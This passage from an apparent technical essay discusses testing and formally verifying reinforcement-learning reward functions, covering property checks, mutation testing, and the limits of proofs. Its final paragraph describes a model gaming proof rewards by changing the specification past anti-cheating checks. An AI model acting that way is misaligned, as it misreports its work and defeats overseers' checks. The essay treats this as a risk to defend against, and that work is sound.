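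Having a different model write the tests is a natural next step, but there is less evidence for it. Neither study measured how often two models misread the same sentence in the same way. In the SWE-Gym audit described earlier, models from two companies usually agreed, but some of the answers they agreed on could have been wrong. Two models or two people who rely on the Humanoid's version 5 page may both copy its mistake. It would help more to give the tester another source, such as the older documentation or a plain statement that hard landings should noticeably lower the reward.

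A person can review the properties instead of the code. This works especially well for generated rewards, because one set of properties can be used to check all 400 candidates. The properties have to describe the task, since each candidate has its own terms and weights. Requiring an output of 5.682 would reject nearly every candidate, but every candidate can be checked against two recorded episodes when one is clearly better than the other. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a similar filter, which compares trajectories and discards misaligned rewards before training.

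Another advantage of properties and metamorphic relations is that the tester doesn't have to predict an exact reward, and can instead say, for example, that one reward should be higher than another. This helps because, according to *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), the inputs most likely to expose an error tend to be those whose correct output is hardest for a model to predict.

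Mutation testing can show whether model-written tests would detect a change to the code, but a good mutation score can't rule out a misreading shared by the code and the tests, because mutation testing treats the current code as correct. Coverage is no better a guide, since Zhao and colleagues found that it is only weakly related to the number of bugs caught when models write tests from faulty code.

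### What a proof would add

Formal verification means proving mathematically that code meets its specification. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) cites as examples CompCert, a verified C compiler, and seL4, a verified operating system kernel. Unlike a test, which checks only the inputs someone runs, a proof covers every input its assumptions allow.

The upper limit on the Humanoid's control cost, worked out earlier, is a small example, since it holds for every permitted set of joint commands. Trying to prove that robots outside the healthy range get no bonus would have been more useful, because the proof would have failed on the old code without anyone having to generate a fallen robot.

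The proof has to apply to the program that runs. "Every nonzero force has a positive cost" is true in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes it false for the running code. A proof about the reward function also does not rule out a simulator bug that returns zero for every contact force.

Most importantly, a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. If someone formalized the version 5 formula, a proof could certify code whose contact cost never exceeds 0.000005. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a framework for certifying rewards learned from human preferences, written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs. One condition in its code is a placeholder that checks only that the dataset isn't empty, so a computer can verify that condition even if the learned reward contradicts every preference in the data.

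The danger grows if a model can edit the specification as well as the code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The paper warns that a model can earn a higher reward either by meeting the intended specification or by changing what has to be proved in a way the anti-cheating checks miss. A team that rewards proofs should therefore have a person approve the specification, then compare it with the one the model submits before giving any reward.
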